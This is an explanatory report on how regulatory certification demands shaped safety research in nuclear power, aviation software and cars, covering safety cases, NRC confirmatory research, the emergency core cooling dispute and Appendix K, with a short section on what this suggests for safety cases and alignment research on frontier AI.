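# Certification-driven safety research in nuclear power, aviation and cars, and what it suggests for AI alignment

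## How certification creates a demand for research

Companies that build reactors, aircraft and cars have to produce evidence that their products are safe, and governments have created agencies and laws to enforce that duty. The evidence consists of tests, calculations, inspections and records of past operation. Often nobody can supply it when a regulator first asks, because it depends on research that hasn't been done, such as how a fuel behaves at a certain temperature or how to check a large amount of software. Research on reactor accidents and on the verification of flight software grew partly out of such demands. A number of AI researchers and companies now want to apply one of the regulators' tools, the safety case, to the most capable AI models, and some would also use it to guide research.

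The terms differ slightly between industries. *Licensing*, the usual form of control in nuclear power, is a regulator's permission to build or operate a particular facility. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Nuclear site licensing* explains that a company in the UK needs a licence to use a site for specified purposes. *Certification* is a formal finding, by a regulator or by the maker under law, that a product meets stated safety requirements. For example, a new airliner design needs a type certificate before airlines can fly it with passengers. Under *self-certification*, which the United States uses for cars, the maker declares that its product complies and the regulator checks afterwards.

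An *acceptance criterion* is a limit or condition that the evidence must satisfy, such as the maximum temperature allowed for the metal cladding around reactor fuel in an accident. A *means of compliance* is a method that the regulator accepts for showing that a product meets a requirement. The best-known one for aircraft software is DO-178C, an industry document on how to develop and verify that software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency recognises it in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. *Certification credit* is the regulator's acceptance that a given method counts towards meeting a requirement. For example, a firm that checks its flight software with an automatic tool gets credit if the regulator lets the tool's result replace a manual review.

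### From a requirement to a research project

SW01, a draft British regulation for the software in ground-based air traffic systems, shows how a requirement leads to research. Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001) describe it in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*. Two of them worked for the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), and the other two for Adelard, a consultancy that had helped with the draft, so they write as advocates of the regulation.

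1. The regulator sets a requirement. The CAA wanted the risk from the software to be tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard phrase in British safety law.
2. The applicant has to show that it meets the requirement. A safe system does not suffice on its own. The company that provides the service also has to supply arguments and evidence, and the evidence has to concern the exact version of the software that it will run.
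3. The available evidence falls short. Testing, according to Penny and colleagues, convinces only for claims of up to about 100,000 hours between failures on average.
4. Someone pays to close the gap. The provider can pay for other kinds of evidence, such as mathematical or automated analysis of the code. Public money can come in too: Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sponsored a framework for arguing the safety of software that companies buy ready-made.

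The time required for testing limits how much reliability it can demonstrate. If failures arrive at a constant average rate, a system with a mean time between failures of *m* hours has a probability of *e*^(−*t*/*m*) of running for *t* hours without one. To claim a mean time of at least *m* with 95% confidence after a test with no failures, this probability must be 5% or less, so the test must last about three times *m*. For *m* = 100,000 hours, that is 300,000 hours, or about 34 years for one copy of the system and four months for a hundred copies running side by side. Demonstrating a mean time ten times as long takes ten times as much testing, and a change to the software can put the whole result in doubt.

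A provider that needs to make a stronger claim than testing can support has to use other evidence. The CAA built this into SW01, which had five levels of assurance evidence. For the higher levels, the CAA expected a second, independent argument with its own evidence.

The fourth step does not always lead to research. An applicant who lacks evidence can instead change the design, add a safety margin or accept operating restrictions until the existing evidence is enough. For example, a reactor owner can run at lower power, and an avionics firm can leave out a novel component. These are respectable ways to achieve safety, but they produce little knowledge about what the applicant avoided. Whether a gap in the evidence leads to a research programme depends on how much the applicant or the government wants the capability that the missing evidence would allow.

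When certification does lead to research, the demand for evidence can lead to work that nobody would otherwise have done, as with the reliability claims above. It can also favor some existing methods over others and delay methods that don't count toward certification.

Certification influences which techniques firms use even where the regulator leaves the choice open. EASA does not require applicants to follow DO-178C, but any alternative has to meet the relevant requirements and ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA has to approve it for the particular product or article. A firm with a delivery date therefore has a reason to follow DO-178C, even if its engineers think another technique finds more errors. Toolmakers and academics who want industrial users in turn have a reason to work on techniques that can earn those users certification credit.

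Delay is harder to measure, but the publication dates in *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration, give a rough idea. DO-178B, the previous edition of the software standard, came out in December 1992. DO-178C followed in December 2011, with a supplement on formal methods, which are techniques for proving mathematically that a program has a given property. In the nineteen years between, applicants could propose formal methods as an alternative, but they had no detailed common guidance on the credit to expect. The standard was probably not the only cause of the delay, since the proof tools of 1992 could not handle much industrial software anyway. But according to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012), a vendor's account, industrial partners in the revision asked for clearer rules on the credit that a qualified tool earns, which suggests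 that doubt about credit was a real problem for them.

### Fixing the method or fixing the goal

The strength of these effects depends on the kind of rule the regulator writes. Penny and colleagues illustrate two kinds with a cliff. A prescriptive rule requires the owner to install a rail one metre high at the edge, while a goal-based rule requires the owner to keep people from falling over, by whatever means the owner chooses. In *The Next Accident Awaits*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Nancy Leveson (2014) counts standards for development processes as prescriptive, as well as standards for product features.

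British regulators moved towards setting goals rather than prescribing actions after two official reports, the Robens Report of 1972 and Lord Cullen's 1990 report on the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster. Penny and colleagues draw several complaints about prescription from these reports. A company that has carried out the required actions has met its legal duty, so after an accident the blame falls on the rule and whoever wrote it. Rules are based on past experience, which can be irrelevant or even dangerous in an innovative industry. Rules also preserve the best practice of the year they were written, so they may eventually stop a company from adopting anything better.

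The last complaint is another example of the delay effect, and it gives the best reason to think that goal-based regulation favors new methods more than prescriptive regulation does. Under a prescriptive rule, the people who drafted the rule worked out how high the rail should be, and an owner who has installed it has little reason to investigate further. Under a goal-based rule, the owner needs its own evidence and gains directly from a cheaper or more convincing way of getting it.

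But the regulator in a goal-based regime still has to judge the argument each applicant submits. Applicants may rely on any of several standards from different industries, each with its own assumptions, and the regulator has to demand roughly equal assurance from all of them. The CAA responded by setting out in advance the limits of an acceptable argument, which brings a goal-based regime part of the way back to prescription. It also wanted more evidence from projects with a novel design or a long chain of inexperienced subcontractors, but Penny and colleagues admit that they could not find an acceptable way to write this into the published document. That failure matters for new technology, where novelty is the main reason to ask for more evidence.

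### The safety case

Under a goal-based regime, the applicant usually submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system has to meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The NASA report *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases* ("assurance case" is the broader term) contrasts this approach with standards and guidelines, which essentially list the evidence to produce, whereas a safety case also has to explain why that evidence is enough.

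*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case in the British nuclear industry to 1965, citing the Nimrod Review, a 2009 inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the same year and connects it with the 1957 fire at Windscale, a plutonium-producing reactor in north-west England. Habli co-wrote both papers, so the second adds little confirmation. *Regulatory reform*, by the consultancy Risktec, traces the concept to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965, which is at least consistent with that date.

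British nuclear safety regulation began before 1965. Windscale had already led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, and the *Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959* provided for the licensing of sites. The term "safety case" may well be newer than the practice. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, attributes it to the HSE, which did not exist until after the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. So 1965 is probably best read as the year when the idea of a safety case entered nuclear law.

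Today ONR requires licensees to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Other British industries followed, generally after a disaster: offshore oil after Piper Alpha, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham crash, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire.

The safety case is the normal method for British reactors, but it is misleading to describe it that way for American reactors and most aircraft, as AI papers often do. Buhl and colleagues, for example, call safety cases common in both nuclear power and aviation. An applicant for a US reactor licence submits a safety analysis report, which compares the design with the rules and acceptance criteria of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1987, according to the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Power Regulation*, the NRC used both performance standards and detailed prescription,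 but relied mainly on prescription. That source is a policy magazine article, too old to show the NRC's present balance between the two.

The evidence on aircraft is more direct. Leveson pointed out in the same 2014 discussion that civil aviation, which has one of the best accident records of any industry, relies on prescriptive regulation and does not use safety cases. Rushby (2016), a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, noted that developers still assured aviation software by following standards, which specify the required evidence but don't document the reasons for requiring it. Another contributor to *The Next Accident Awaits* disagreed with Leveson, arguing that the FAA's certification documents do form a safety case, and generally a pretty good one. Much of this dispute is about whether an argument counts as a safety case if nobody has written it out as one. Under the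 definition above it does not, so aviation is mostly not an example of the safety-case approach.

If much of the research in these industries was done to meet rules, numerical limits and standards, its history is evidence about regulators demanding proof of safety in any form, and only weak evidence about safety cases. Direct evidence for safety cases is also thin. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

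### The question for AI

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Alignment research* aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to show that they do. Interest in safety cases for frontier AI has grown quickly since 2024. Feakins and colleagues report that safety cases appear in a research agenda at the UK's AI Security Institute and in the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among other places. OpenAI issued safety-case guidelines in 2026.

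AI is regulated very differently from nuclear reactors. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. In those four industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and developers have to demonstrate that they stay within it, while AI relies mainly on companies governing themselves under voluntary commitments. An AI developer with a gap in its safety evidence may therefore be free to go ahead anyway, which gives it less reason to fund research to fill that gap.

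Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative safety case with the objective of keeping an AI system's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. Demonstrating this through trouble-free operation alone would take thirty million years, by the same arithmetic as for air traffic software. They instead argue that the system is not capable enough to do such harm, which developers can support by testing for dangerous capabilities. That argument fails for much more capable systems. They write that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of those systems, and that doing so will take significant research into new techniques.

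The research that a safety case creates demand for depends on what the case has to cover. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases so far concentrate on the moment of deployment, when the developer has tested a finished model and found nothing wrong. In aerospace, they argue, a system is safe to deploy because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests before release are only one part of the argument. They come from the safety engineering community and are defending its methods, but their point still matters for research priorities. A case about the finished model creates demand for better tests, while one that covers the model's whole life would also create demand for work on training data, training methods and monitoring after release.

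It is an open question whether the evidence a safety case would need should decide what alignment researchers work on. The CAA could at least state, in hours, how much evidence a reliability claim lacked. It is much less clear that anyone can specify in advance what would show that an AI system pursues what its developers intend, and a research agenda built on the wrong specification would still have the selection and delay effects.

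## Confirmatory research at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

A nuclear regulator has to judge safety evidence from companies with a financial stake in the decision. The NRC deals with this partly by commissioning its own research, usually called *confirmatory research*, to check the companies' safety claims independently. It has done this for half a century, and the programme is a clear case of a regulator, rather than an applicant, turning a demand for evidence into research.

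### Why Congress created a separate research office

Until 1975 a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), both regulated and promoted civilian nuclear power in the United States, according to the NRC's *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research* (2010). The AEC funded reactor development and also decided whether reactors were safe enough to license, so a bad result from a safety experiment could damage its own programme. A public dispute over emergency cooling in the early 1970s made this conflict of interest hard to ignore.

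The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* abolished the AEC and divided its work. Research and development on energy sources went to a new agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Licensing and regulation went to the NRC, which opened in January 1975. Congress declared that the separation was in the public interest and that each side should have adequate technical resources.

Without its own research, the regulator would have had to get technical answers from the reactor developers it had just separated from, or from the industry. Section 205 therefore created a research office, which can carry out or contract for any research that the Commission "deems necessary" for licensing and regulation. Section 201 transferred the staff needed for this research "for the purpose of confirmatory assessment relating to licensing and other regulation".

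The act does not define confirmatory assessment. Read alongside the rest of the law, the phrase mainly excludes developing the industry's technology. The NRC can pay to find out whether an emergency cooling system would work, but designing a better one is a job for the manufacturer or the Energy Department. The boundary has never been sharp. Later, apparently in 1977, Congress required the NRC to draw up a long-term plan for projects to develop "new or improved safety systems", which comes close to development work, although the requirement covers only the plan. The words "deems necessary" also let the Commission decide how far its research should go.

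Spending in the 1980s followed the division fairly closely. The National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development*, an appendix to a 1986 review of the NRC's research, puts the Energy Department's fiscal 1986 budget for civilian nuclear research and development at about $182 million, at least 70% of it for advanced reactors. The NRC planned to spend about $108 million, all of it on safety research for reactors of the current type.

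### From a request to a recalculation

The process normally starts when staff in one of the NRC's licensing offices cannot settle a question from the application in front of them. The 1974 act tasks these offices with recommending research, and by the 1980s they did so by sending "user request" memoranda to the research office. The research office turns a request into a project and contracts it out, because the NRC does almost no research itself. Congress barred the agency from building its own research facilities and directed it to the national laboratories, the government-owned research centres that had done most of the AEC's safety work. Other federal agencies must supply the research services the NRC requests, and the NRC reimburses them.

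The research produces data, computer codes that simulate reactor accidents, guidance on what the staff will accept, and occasionally grounds for changing a rule. The codes matter most for confirmatory work, because staff cannot break a main cooling pipe at a working power station to check an application. One of the codes, TRACE, simulates the flow of water, steam and heat through a reactor's cooling system. Staff use it to check some applications, but not all.

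1. The applicant submits its own analysis of an accident, which it has made with its own code.
2. NRC staff or a contractor build a separate model of the same plant in TRACE. They divide the pipes, the reactor vessel and the fuel into small cells, and the code calculates how the mass, momentum and energy of the water and steam in each cell change from moment to moment.
3. Analysts compare the code's predictions with experiments that resemble the accident, to learn how far they can trust it.
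4. They run the accident and set the result beside the applicant's.
5. If the two results differ, the staff look for the reason and put formal questions to the applicant.

The comparison often concerns the acceptance criterion for the temperature of the fuel cladding. A very simplified calculation shows how much can depend on it. The cladding heats up as long as the fuel gives off heat faster than the coolant removes it, and its temperature peaks when the two rates are equal:

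*q* = *h* × (*T* − *T*c)

Here *q* is the heat reaching each unit area of the cladding's surface, *T* is the cladding temperature and *T*c is the coolant temperature. The coefficient *h* measures how readily heat passes from the cladding into the coolant, and engineers determine it largely from experiments.

Suppose an applicant calculates a peak temperature of 1,050 °C with coolant at 130 °C, a difference of 920 degrees. The American limit is about 1,204 °C (2,200 °F), so the design appears to pass with 154 degrees to spare. But suppose the staff's code, which is based on different experiments, uses a value of *h* that is 15% lower. For the same heat, the difference rises to 920/0.85, or about 1,082 degrees, which brings the peak to 1,212 °C, and the design fails.

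The staff would not reject the application on that basis alone, since their own model could be wrong. But they would know which coefficient to ask about, and which experiment to request if existing ones could not determine its value. The value of that coefficient is a much more specific research question than "is the reactor safe?", and it arises directly from having a numerical limit and two conflicting calculations to compare with it.

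However, the check is less independent than it looks, because two codes can rely on the same experiments or make the same simplification. Their agreement is then weak evidence that either is right. Both codes can also be accurate but applied to the wrong accident.

### Research before anyone asks

Licensing offices request research on problems that somebody has already noticed. A regulator can also do *anticipatory research*, which it starts before any application or rule requires the answer. The early history of the NRC gives a good reason to do some.

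In fiscal year 1975 the NRC spent its research budget mainly on the behaviour of cooling water and on accident analysis. Most of that work dealt with the sudden rupture of a large cooling pipe, the accident that the licensing rules focused on. But the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began with a minor fault and a valve that stuck open, and the operators made it worse because they misread what was happening. The Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 estimate of accident risks, had already identified small leaks and human error as sources of risk. The NRC moved much of its research money from large pipe breaks to more complex accidents, including those in which the fuel melts, only after Three Mile Island.

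*Revitalizing Nuclear Safety Research* (National Research Council, 1986) makes the fullest argument for anticipatory research at the NRC. Its committee accepted that most of the NRC's research should address present or expected regulatory problems, but argued that research devoted wholly to supporting existing or proposed rules would miss the unexpected, and that the NRC should keep part of its budget for exploratory work. For example, the NRC had to learn what safety standards future reactor types should meet, but it could not bill an applicant for that research before one existed.

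Exploratory research is also the easiest kind to cut. The National Research Council observed that when budgets shrink, the first projects to go are those without an obvious, immediate and guaranteed payoff. A confirmatory project has a licensing office waiting for its results, whereas an exploratory one usually has only the researchers who proposed it. The research office now has a programme, Future-Focused Research, that funds exploratory ideas from staff before any licensing office requests them. This gives such ideas some protection from competition with confirmatory work, but the programme is small compared with the research that licensing offices request.

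### A peak in 1981 and a critical review

The NRC's research budget quadrupled in its first six years and then fell by half in the next five, according to the appendix to the 1986 review. The dollar amounts below are not adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | Research budget | National laboratories' share | Universities' share | Private sector's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $52 million | 86.0% | 1.6% | 8.0% |
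| 1981 (peak) | $209 million | 85.9% | 4.3% | 6.0% |
| 1986 (planned) | $108 million | 83.4% | 2.9% | 10.4% |

Part of the fall came from ending the programme's most expensive project, a test reactor in Idaho for loss-of-coolant experiments. The Reagan administration also wanted to cut federal spending and thought that private companies should do more. So the fall does not by itself show that the NRC had abandoned necessary work.

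Better evidence of that comes from a 1986 report to Congress by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert body that reviews licence applications and advises the Commission. The planned research budget for fiscal year 1987 had dropped from $128.6 million to $99 million within months. The report found that research still covered most of the important questions, but it also listed studies that the NRC had stopped and would eventually need (Ward, 1986). For example, the NRC proposed to keep funding research on the ageing of equipment that regular maintenance could keep reliable, but to end work on electrical equipment whose performance in an accident or fire nobody could yet assure. The committee disagreed with that choice, although it thought some other projects could be cut without much harm.

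Roughly adjusted for consumer prices, the 1981 research budget was over $700 million in today's money. The Commission has requested $892.3 million for all its work in fiscal year 2027, including licensing and inspection, about 8% less than its 2026 budget, according to Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026). Research on the 1981 scale would take up more than three-quarters of the 2027 request. In 1986, after the cuts, research still made up almost a third of the agency's budget.

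While these cuts were under way, NRC chairman Joseph Palladino asked the National Research Council to review the programme. The review committee declined to name a proper level of funding and concentrated on how the NRC ran the research. The committee's chapter on management, *Eliminating Barriers to an Effective Program of Nuclear Safety Research*, contains 23 recommendations and is blunt for an official review.

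The committee's main complaint was that the NRC lacked a research philosophy, meaning an agreed basis for deciding which questions deserved funding and when a project had served its purpose. The research office had issued a long-range plan every year since 1981, but the plans mostly described projects already under way. The five commissioners did not provide direction either, and the committee suggested that Congress reconsider whether a single administrator would manage the agency better.

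The request process did not work in practice. Licensing staff sent memoranda and the research office sent back reports, but the two groups had little real discussion. Licensing staff thought the researchers sponsored a great deal of work but did little to bring the results together in a usable form. The letters meant to summarise results for them apparently went unread or were not useful. The committee wanted staff from both sides to meet for an hour or two at least once a week, and to write joint papers on what they knew about a regulatory question and what they still needed to find out.

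This is a serious problem for the idea that certification guides research. The law required the licensing offices to recommend research, and a formal channel connected the people who had safety questions to those who controlled research funding. Yet the committee found little interest in or understanding of the research programme outside the research office.

The clearest gap was in human factors, the study of how operators and other staff perform and make mistakes. Seven years after Three Mile Island, the annual research budget included almost nothing for it. The committee took this as a sign that something was seriously wrong with how the NRC set priorities. Budget cuts contributed to the neglect. It may also have arisen partly because research on operators had far fewer established laboratories, computer codes and numerical limits to draw on than work on pipes and cooling water, though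 this is an inference.

National laboratories did more than 80% of the NRC's research, and the committee also found no sign that the NRC had chosen them because they had all the best people or proposals. Money moved easily between federal bodies, the laboratories had the equipment, and using them avoided the appearance of a conflict of interest with industry. Contracting with universities was so cumbersome that the NRC sometimes sent an academic to a laboratory that already had an NRC contract and had the laboratory subcontract the work back, a practice the committee called "of dubious legality". The committee recommended open competition, research grants and independent peer review.

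The committee was less concerned about industry paying for research, as long as the NRC kept access to the raw data and the expertise to interpret them. It thought the NRC should pay when its independence could be compromised, when it needed an answer quickly, or when a question was too uncertain for anyone to specify what industry should study. These conditions are a useful test of when confirmatory research needs public control.

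These findings are the judgement of an expert panel, which did not measure how much the research had improved safety. The panel acknowledged very good work in the programme, and its criticisms were about management, which is easier for outsiders to see than the value of an experiment. But the safeguards committee independently noticed the absence of human factors research in the same year, so at least that finding does not depend on one panel.

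### The Commission's response and later reviews

The NRC's *Disposition of Recommendations of Natl Research Council* gives the Commission's view of the review and the actions it would take. According to a later briefing to the commissioners at an NRC meeting, the Commission also created a committee in 1987 to review its research, a step that closely matched one of the 23 recommendations.

The 1986 reviewers also wanted Congress to stop requiring the safeguards committee to report on the research programme every year. They found that the reports had no apparent effect, and the committee itself had asked to be relieved of the duty. But the committee later reviewed the programme again, under guidance that the Commission issued in 1997. Its 2021 review considered the need for the research, its scope and balance, and how the research office chose projects and prepared for future needs. Most of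 these topics are close to the weaknesses identified in 1986, which suggests that the Commission had at least accepted them as the right things to ask about.

The 2021 review also recommended holding reviews every three years instead of every two, which NRC staff supported. The next review, in March 2025, covered 11 projects in depth, according to the staff's reply to the NRC committee. Two months later, the White House ordered a much larger change.

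### The reorganisation of 2025 and 2026

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directs the NRC to reorganise so that it can process licence applications quickly and encourage new technology. According to the Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300*, the order is based on the argument that national and economic security require abundant energy, including nuclear power. The administration contrasts the 133 reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978 with the country's record since then.

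In February 2026 the NRC announced that it would reorganise around new reactors, operating reactors, and nuclear materials and waste, and that it aimed to finish by the end of September (NRC, 2026). According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction*, the research office becomes a support office outside those three business lines and takes over the agency's technical training. The NRC intends its research programme to be "right-sized" and to draw on related work, including the Energy Department's research through the national laboratories.

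At an agency with a shrinking budget, "right-sized" probably means smaller, though the term doesn't specify a size. The NRC cannot abolish the research office without new legislation, because Congress created it by statute. But the same statute gives the Commission wide discretion over what research is necessary, so the office could continue to exist and still lose much of its programme.

The Commission argues that the old structure was slow, and that combining licensing and inspection for each kind of facility creates a single point of accountability and lets the two teams work together from the start of a project. In May 2026 the NRC (2026) listed its achievements in the year since the order. It had issued TerraPower the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, and had finished one licence renewal in under twelve months, its fastest ever. It had also completed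 a new licensing framework for advanced reactors nearly two years before Congress's deadline. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, presents the new rules as a way to speed up safe deployment. These results are real, but they are about speed, and a year is far too short to show any effect on reactor safety.

The 1986 review gives some support to the Commission's position on research. Its committee complained that the NRC and the Energy Department exchanged far too little safety research, and recommended that they share results regularly. There is little reason to pay for the same experiment twice if one good experiment would be enough.

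The critics are concerned about who is left to judge the results. Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) reported that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months, including many senior executives and technical experts, and had added only 59. The net loss of 451 is large for an agency that is asking Congress to fund about 2,600 full-time positions in 2027. Senators at the hearing worried about faster licensing, and some NRC leaders also had doubts about the drive for efficiency, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*, which covers a plan to reuse data from the Energy and Defense Departments.

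The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. In *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to Nieh, GAO warned that the NRC had found it difficult to hire and keep the staff it needs to license advanced reactors, just as it expects more applications for them. The letter concerns licensing staff rather than researchers, but confirmatory research depends on licensing staff too, because they have to recognise a doubtful claim before they can ask anyone to check it.

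Energy Department laboratories have done most of the NRC's research from the beginning, so the NRC's reliance on them matters less than who chose the question. When the NRC commissions a laboratory, it can ask for the test most likely to expose a weakness in an applicant's design. If it instead reuses results that the Energy Department commissioned to help develop a reactor, it gets answers to a developer's questions. Congress separated regulation from development in 1974 to avoid depending on such answers. The data may still be good, but to find out, the NRC needs access to the raw results, enough money to repeat or extend a doubtful test, and people who can tell when it should.

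The reforms will also raise new research questions. The NRC is reconsidering its reliance on the linear no-threshold model, the assumption that harm from radiation is proportional to the dose, even at very low doses. Relaxing that assumption safely would require strong evidence on health effects. In 1986, when the NRC proposed to stop funding the scientific bodies that assess such evidence, the safeguards committee strongly urged it to continue.

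## The emergency core cooling dispute and the experiments that followed

The dispute that exposed the AEC's conflict of interest was over emergency core cooling systems, which put water back on the fuel after a reactor loses its coolant. It is probably the most complete example of a licensing question driving research. Regulators had to decide whether these systems would work before anyone had tested one on a large reactor, and laboratories in three countries worked for about twenty years to find out.

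### Why the fuel needs water within minutes

In most power reactors, ordinary water flows past thousands of thin zirconium-alloy tubes, called cladding, that hold pellets of uranium oxide. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* defines a loss-of-coolant accident as a pipe break that lets water out faster than the normal supply can replace it. Applicants must consider breaks up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe, with water escaping from both ends.

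Losing the water stops the chain reaction, but the radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, the fuel still gives off about 100 megawatts a hundred seconds after shutdown. Warming roughly 100 tonnes of fuel and cladding by one degree takes about 40 megajoules, so with no cooling the core would heat up by 100/40 = 2.5 degrees per second. The cladding can reach 600 °C within seconds, as heat stored in the pellets spreads outwards. From there the average rod would take about four minutes to reach 1,200 °C, and a rod producing twice the average power would take about two.

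Near that temperature, the zirconium in the cladding reacts with steam, which adds heat and releases hydrogen. The reaction speeds up as the metal gets hotter. The reaction also makes the cladding brittle, so the sudden cooling when emergency water arrives can shatter it. The fuel pellets may then collapse into a heap that water cannot cool.

### The Semiscale tests and the hearing

Emergency cooling became critical to licensing in the late 1960s. Manufacturers had begun to sell much larger reactors, and AEC advisers concluded that if the core of one melted, it could break through the containment building. After that, the argument for safety depended heavily on the emergency water reaching the fuel.

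The AEC investigated this in Idaho with Semiscale, a small apparatus without nuclear fuel. In tests in late 1970 and early 1971, researchers heated a nine-inch core electrically, let the cooling water escape and injected emergency water. The emergency water should have run down to the bottom of the vessel and risen through the core, but steam pressure blocked it, and about 90% flowed out through the simulated break without reaching the core.

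Semiscale was a poor model of a power station. A small vessel has more wall area relative to the volume of water inside, so its walls boil off a larger share of the water, and steam in a narrow channel can hold back water that would get down a wider one. But nobody knew how much less water would bypass the core of a full-size reactor, because no one had done a large enough experiment.

The AEC still had to act, and on 29 June 1971 it issued four interim acceptance criteria, including a cladding temperature limit of 2,300 °F. According to the judgment in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), published in the Environmental Law Reporter, the AEC applied the criteria at once because it wanted to act on information from Semiscale and from changes in industry designs. The interim criteria gave applicants something they could calculate, whereas a much broader requirement that had taken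 effect about five weeks earlier called for a system to provide "abundant emergency core cooling".

In November 1971 the AEC began a rulemaking to decide whether to keep these criteria. The hearing opened in January 1972, and its sessions took up about six months of the next year and a half. The best-known critics were Daniel Ford and the physicist Henry Kendall, who represented the Union of Concerned Scientists. Ford had studied economics, not science, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*, a profile written when he was in his twenties. He and Kendall relied heavily on the AEC's own documents and the doubts of its experts.

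Some of those experts had serious doubts. Morris Rosen, a member of the AEC's regulatory staff, told its safety advisers that the more people learned about emergency cooling, the worse things looked. He also asked whether there would be turmoil if later experiments showed that designs had to change.

Meanwhile the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and others petitioned the AEC to shut down twenty reactors or reduce their power, arguing that the interim criteria did not ensure that emergency cooling would work. The AEC refused, saying that the law required "reasonable assurance" of safety, not an absolute guarantee, and that the criteria met this standard. In May 1975 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal. The judges reasoned that if critical testimony were enough to force a shutdown, the AEC could never hold a hearing on stricter rules without risking the shutdown of every plant that met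 the old ones.

That is a sensible argument about incentives, but the court considered only whether the AEC had acted reasonably and lawfully, not whether the cooling systems would work. It also noted that the petitioners had stayed out of the hearing on the criteria. So reactors kept running on a legal finding of reasonable assurance while the main technical question was still open.

### Pessimistic assumptions in place of knowledge

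The AEC announced its permanent rule in December 1973. An emergency cooling system passes if calculations for a range of pipe breaks meet five criteria, which are still in the Code of Federal Regulations:

- The cladding gets no hotter than 2,200 °F (about 1,204 °C).
- Oxidation nowhere uses up more than 17% of the cladding's thickness.
- The cladding produces no more than 1% of the hydrogen that it would if all the metal around the fuel reacted.
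- Any change in the shape of the core leaves it possible to cool.
- The system then keeps the core cool for as long as its remaining radioactivity requires.

The temperature limit was 100 °F lower than the interim one, and the oxidation limit was new. It came largely from work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where researchers oxidised pieces of unused cladding and squeezed rings of it to see whether they would bend or crack.

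The criteria apply to calculated results, so the assumptions behind the calculation matter as much as the limits. The AEC set many of those assumptions in Appendix K, which it issued with the rule, and deliberately made them pessimistic.

| What the analyst might not know | What Appendix K requires |
|---|---|
| How much heat the fuel still produces | Use 120% of the values in a 1971 draft standard |
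| The reactor's exact power before the accident | Assume at least 102% of the licensed power |
| How fast hot cladding reacts with steam | Use the Baker-Just equation, from a 1962 laboratory report |
| Whether water briefly cools the fuel again while the reactor is emptying | Assume that efficient boiling does not resume during this period |
| How much emergency water bypasses the core | Discard the water injected while bypass continues |
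| Which emergency equipment fails | Assume the most damaging single failure |

In the rough calculation above, the extra 20% of heat alone would cut the four minutes to three minutes and twenty seconds.

These assumptions let licensing continue despite gaps in knowledge. For example, the Semiscale tests had not settled how much emergency water would reach the fuel. Under Appendix K, an applicant could leave the doubtful water out of its calculation. If the calculated cladding temperature still stayed below 2,200 °F, the true amount of water did not affect the licence.

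This is a reasonable way to handle an unknown quantity when people know which direction is worse. It has two main drawbacks. An owner may have to run the reactor at lower power to meet a limit that a real accident would not approach. A pessimistic analysis can also lead engineers to prepare for the wrong accident. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule from 2026, acknowledges that relaxing the analysis of the largest breaks could let some owners adjust their equipment to cope better with smaller, more likely ones.

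Applicants could still gain from research if the regulator let them replace a pessimistic assumption with a realistic one. At first, Appendix K allowed little of this.

### LOFT and the large-scale experiments

After 1975, the NRC, which had a new mandate for confirmatory research, took over much of the experimental work. Some of the experiments were separate-effects tests, which isolate one process, such as water rising through a bundle of hot rods. In the FLECHT tests, for example, Westinghouse engineers flooded full-length, electrically heated rods from below and measured how quickly they cooled. Tests like these can measure a heat-transfer coefficient precisely, but they cannot show how the pumps, pipes, steam and fuel affect each other during an accident.

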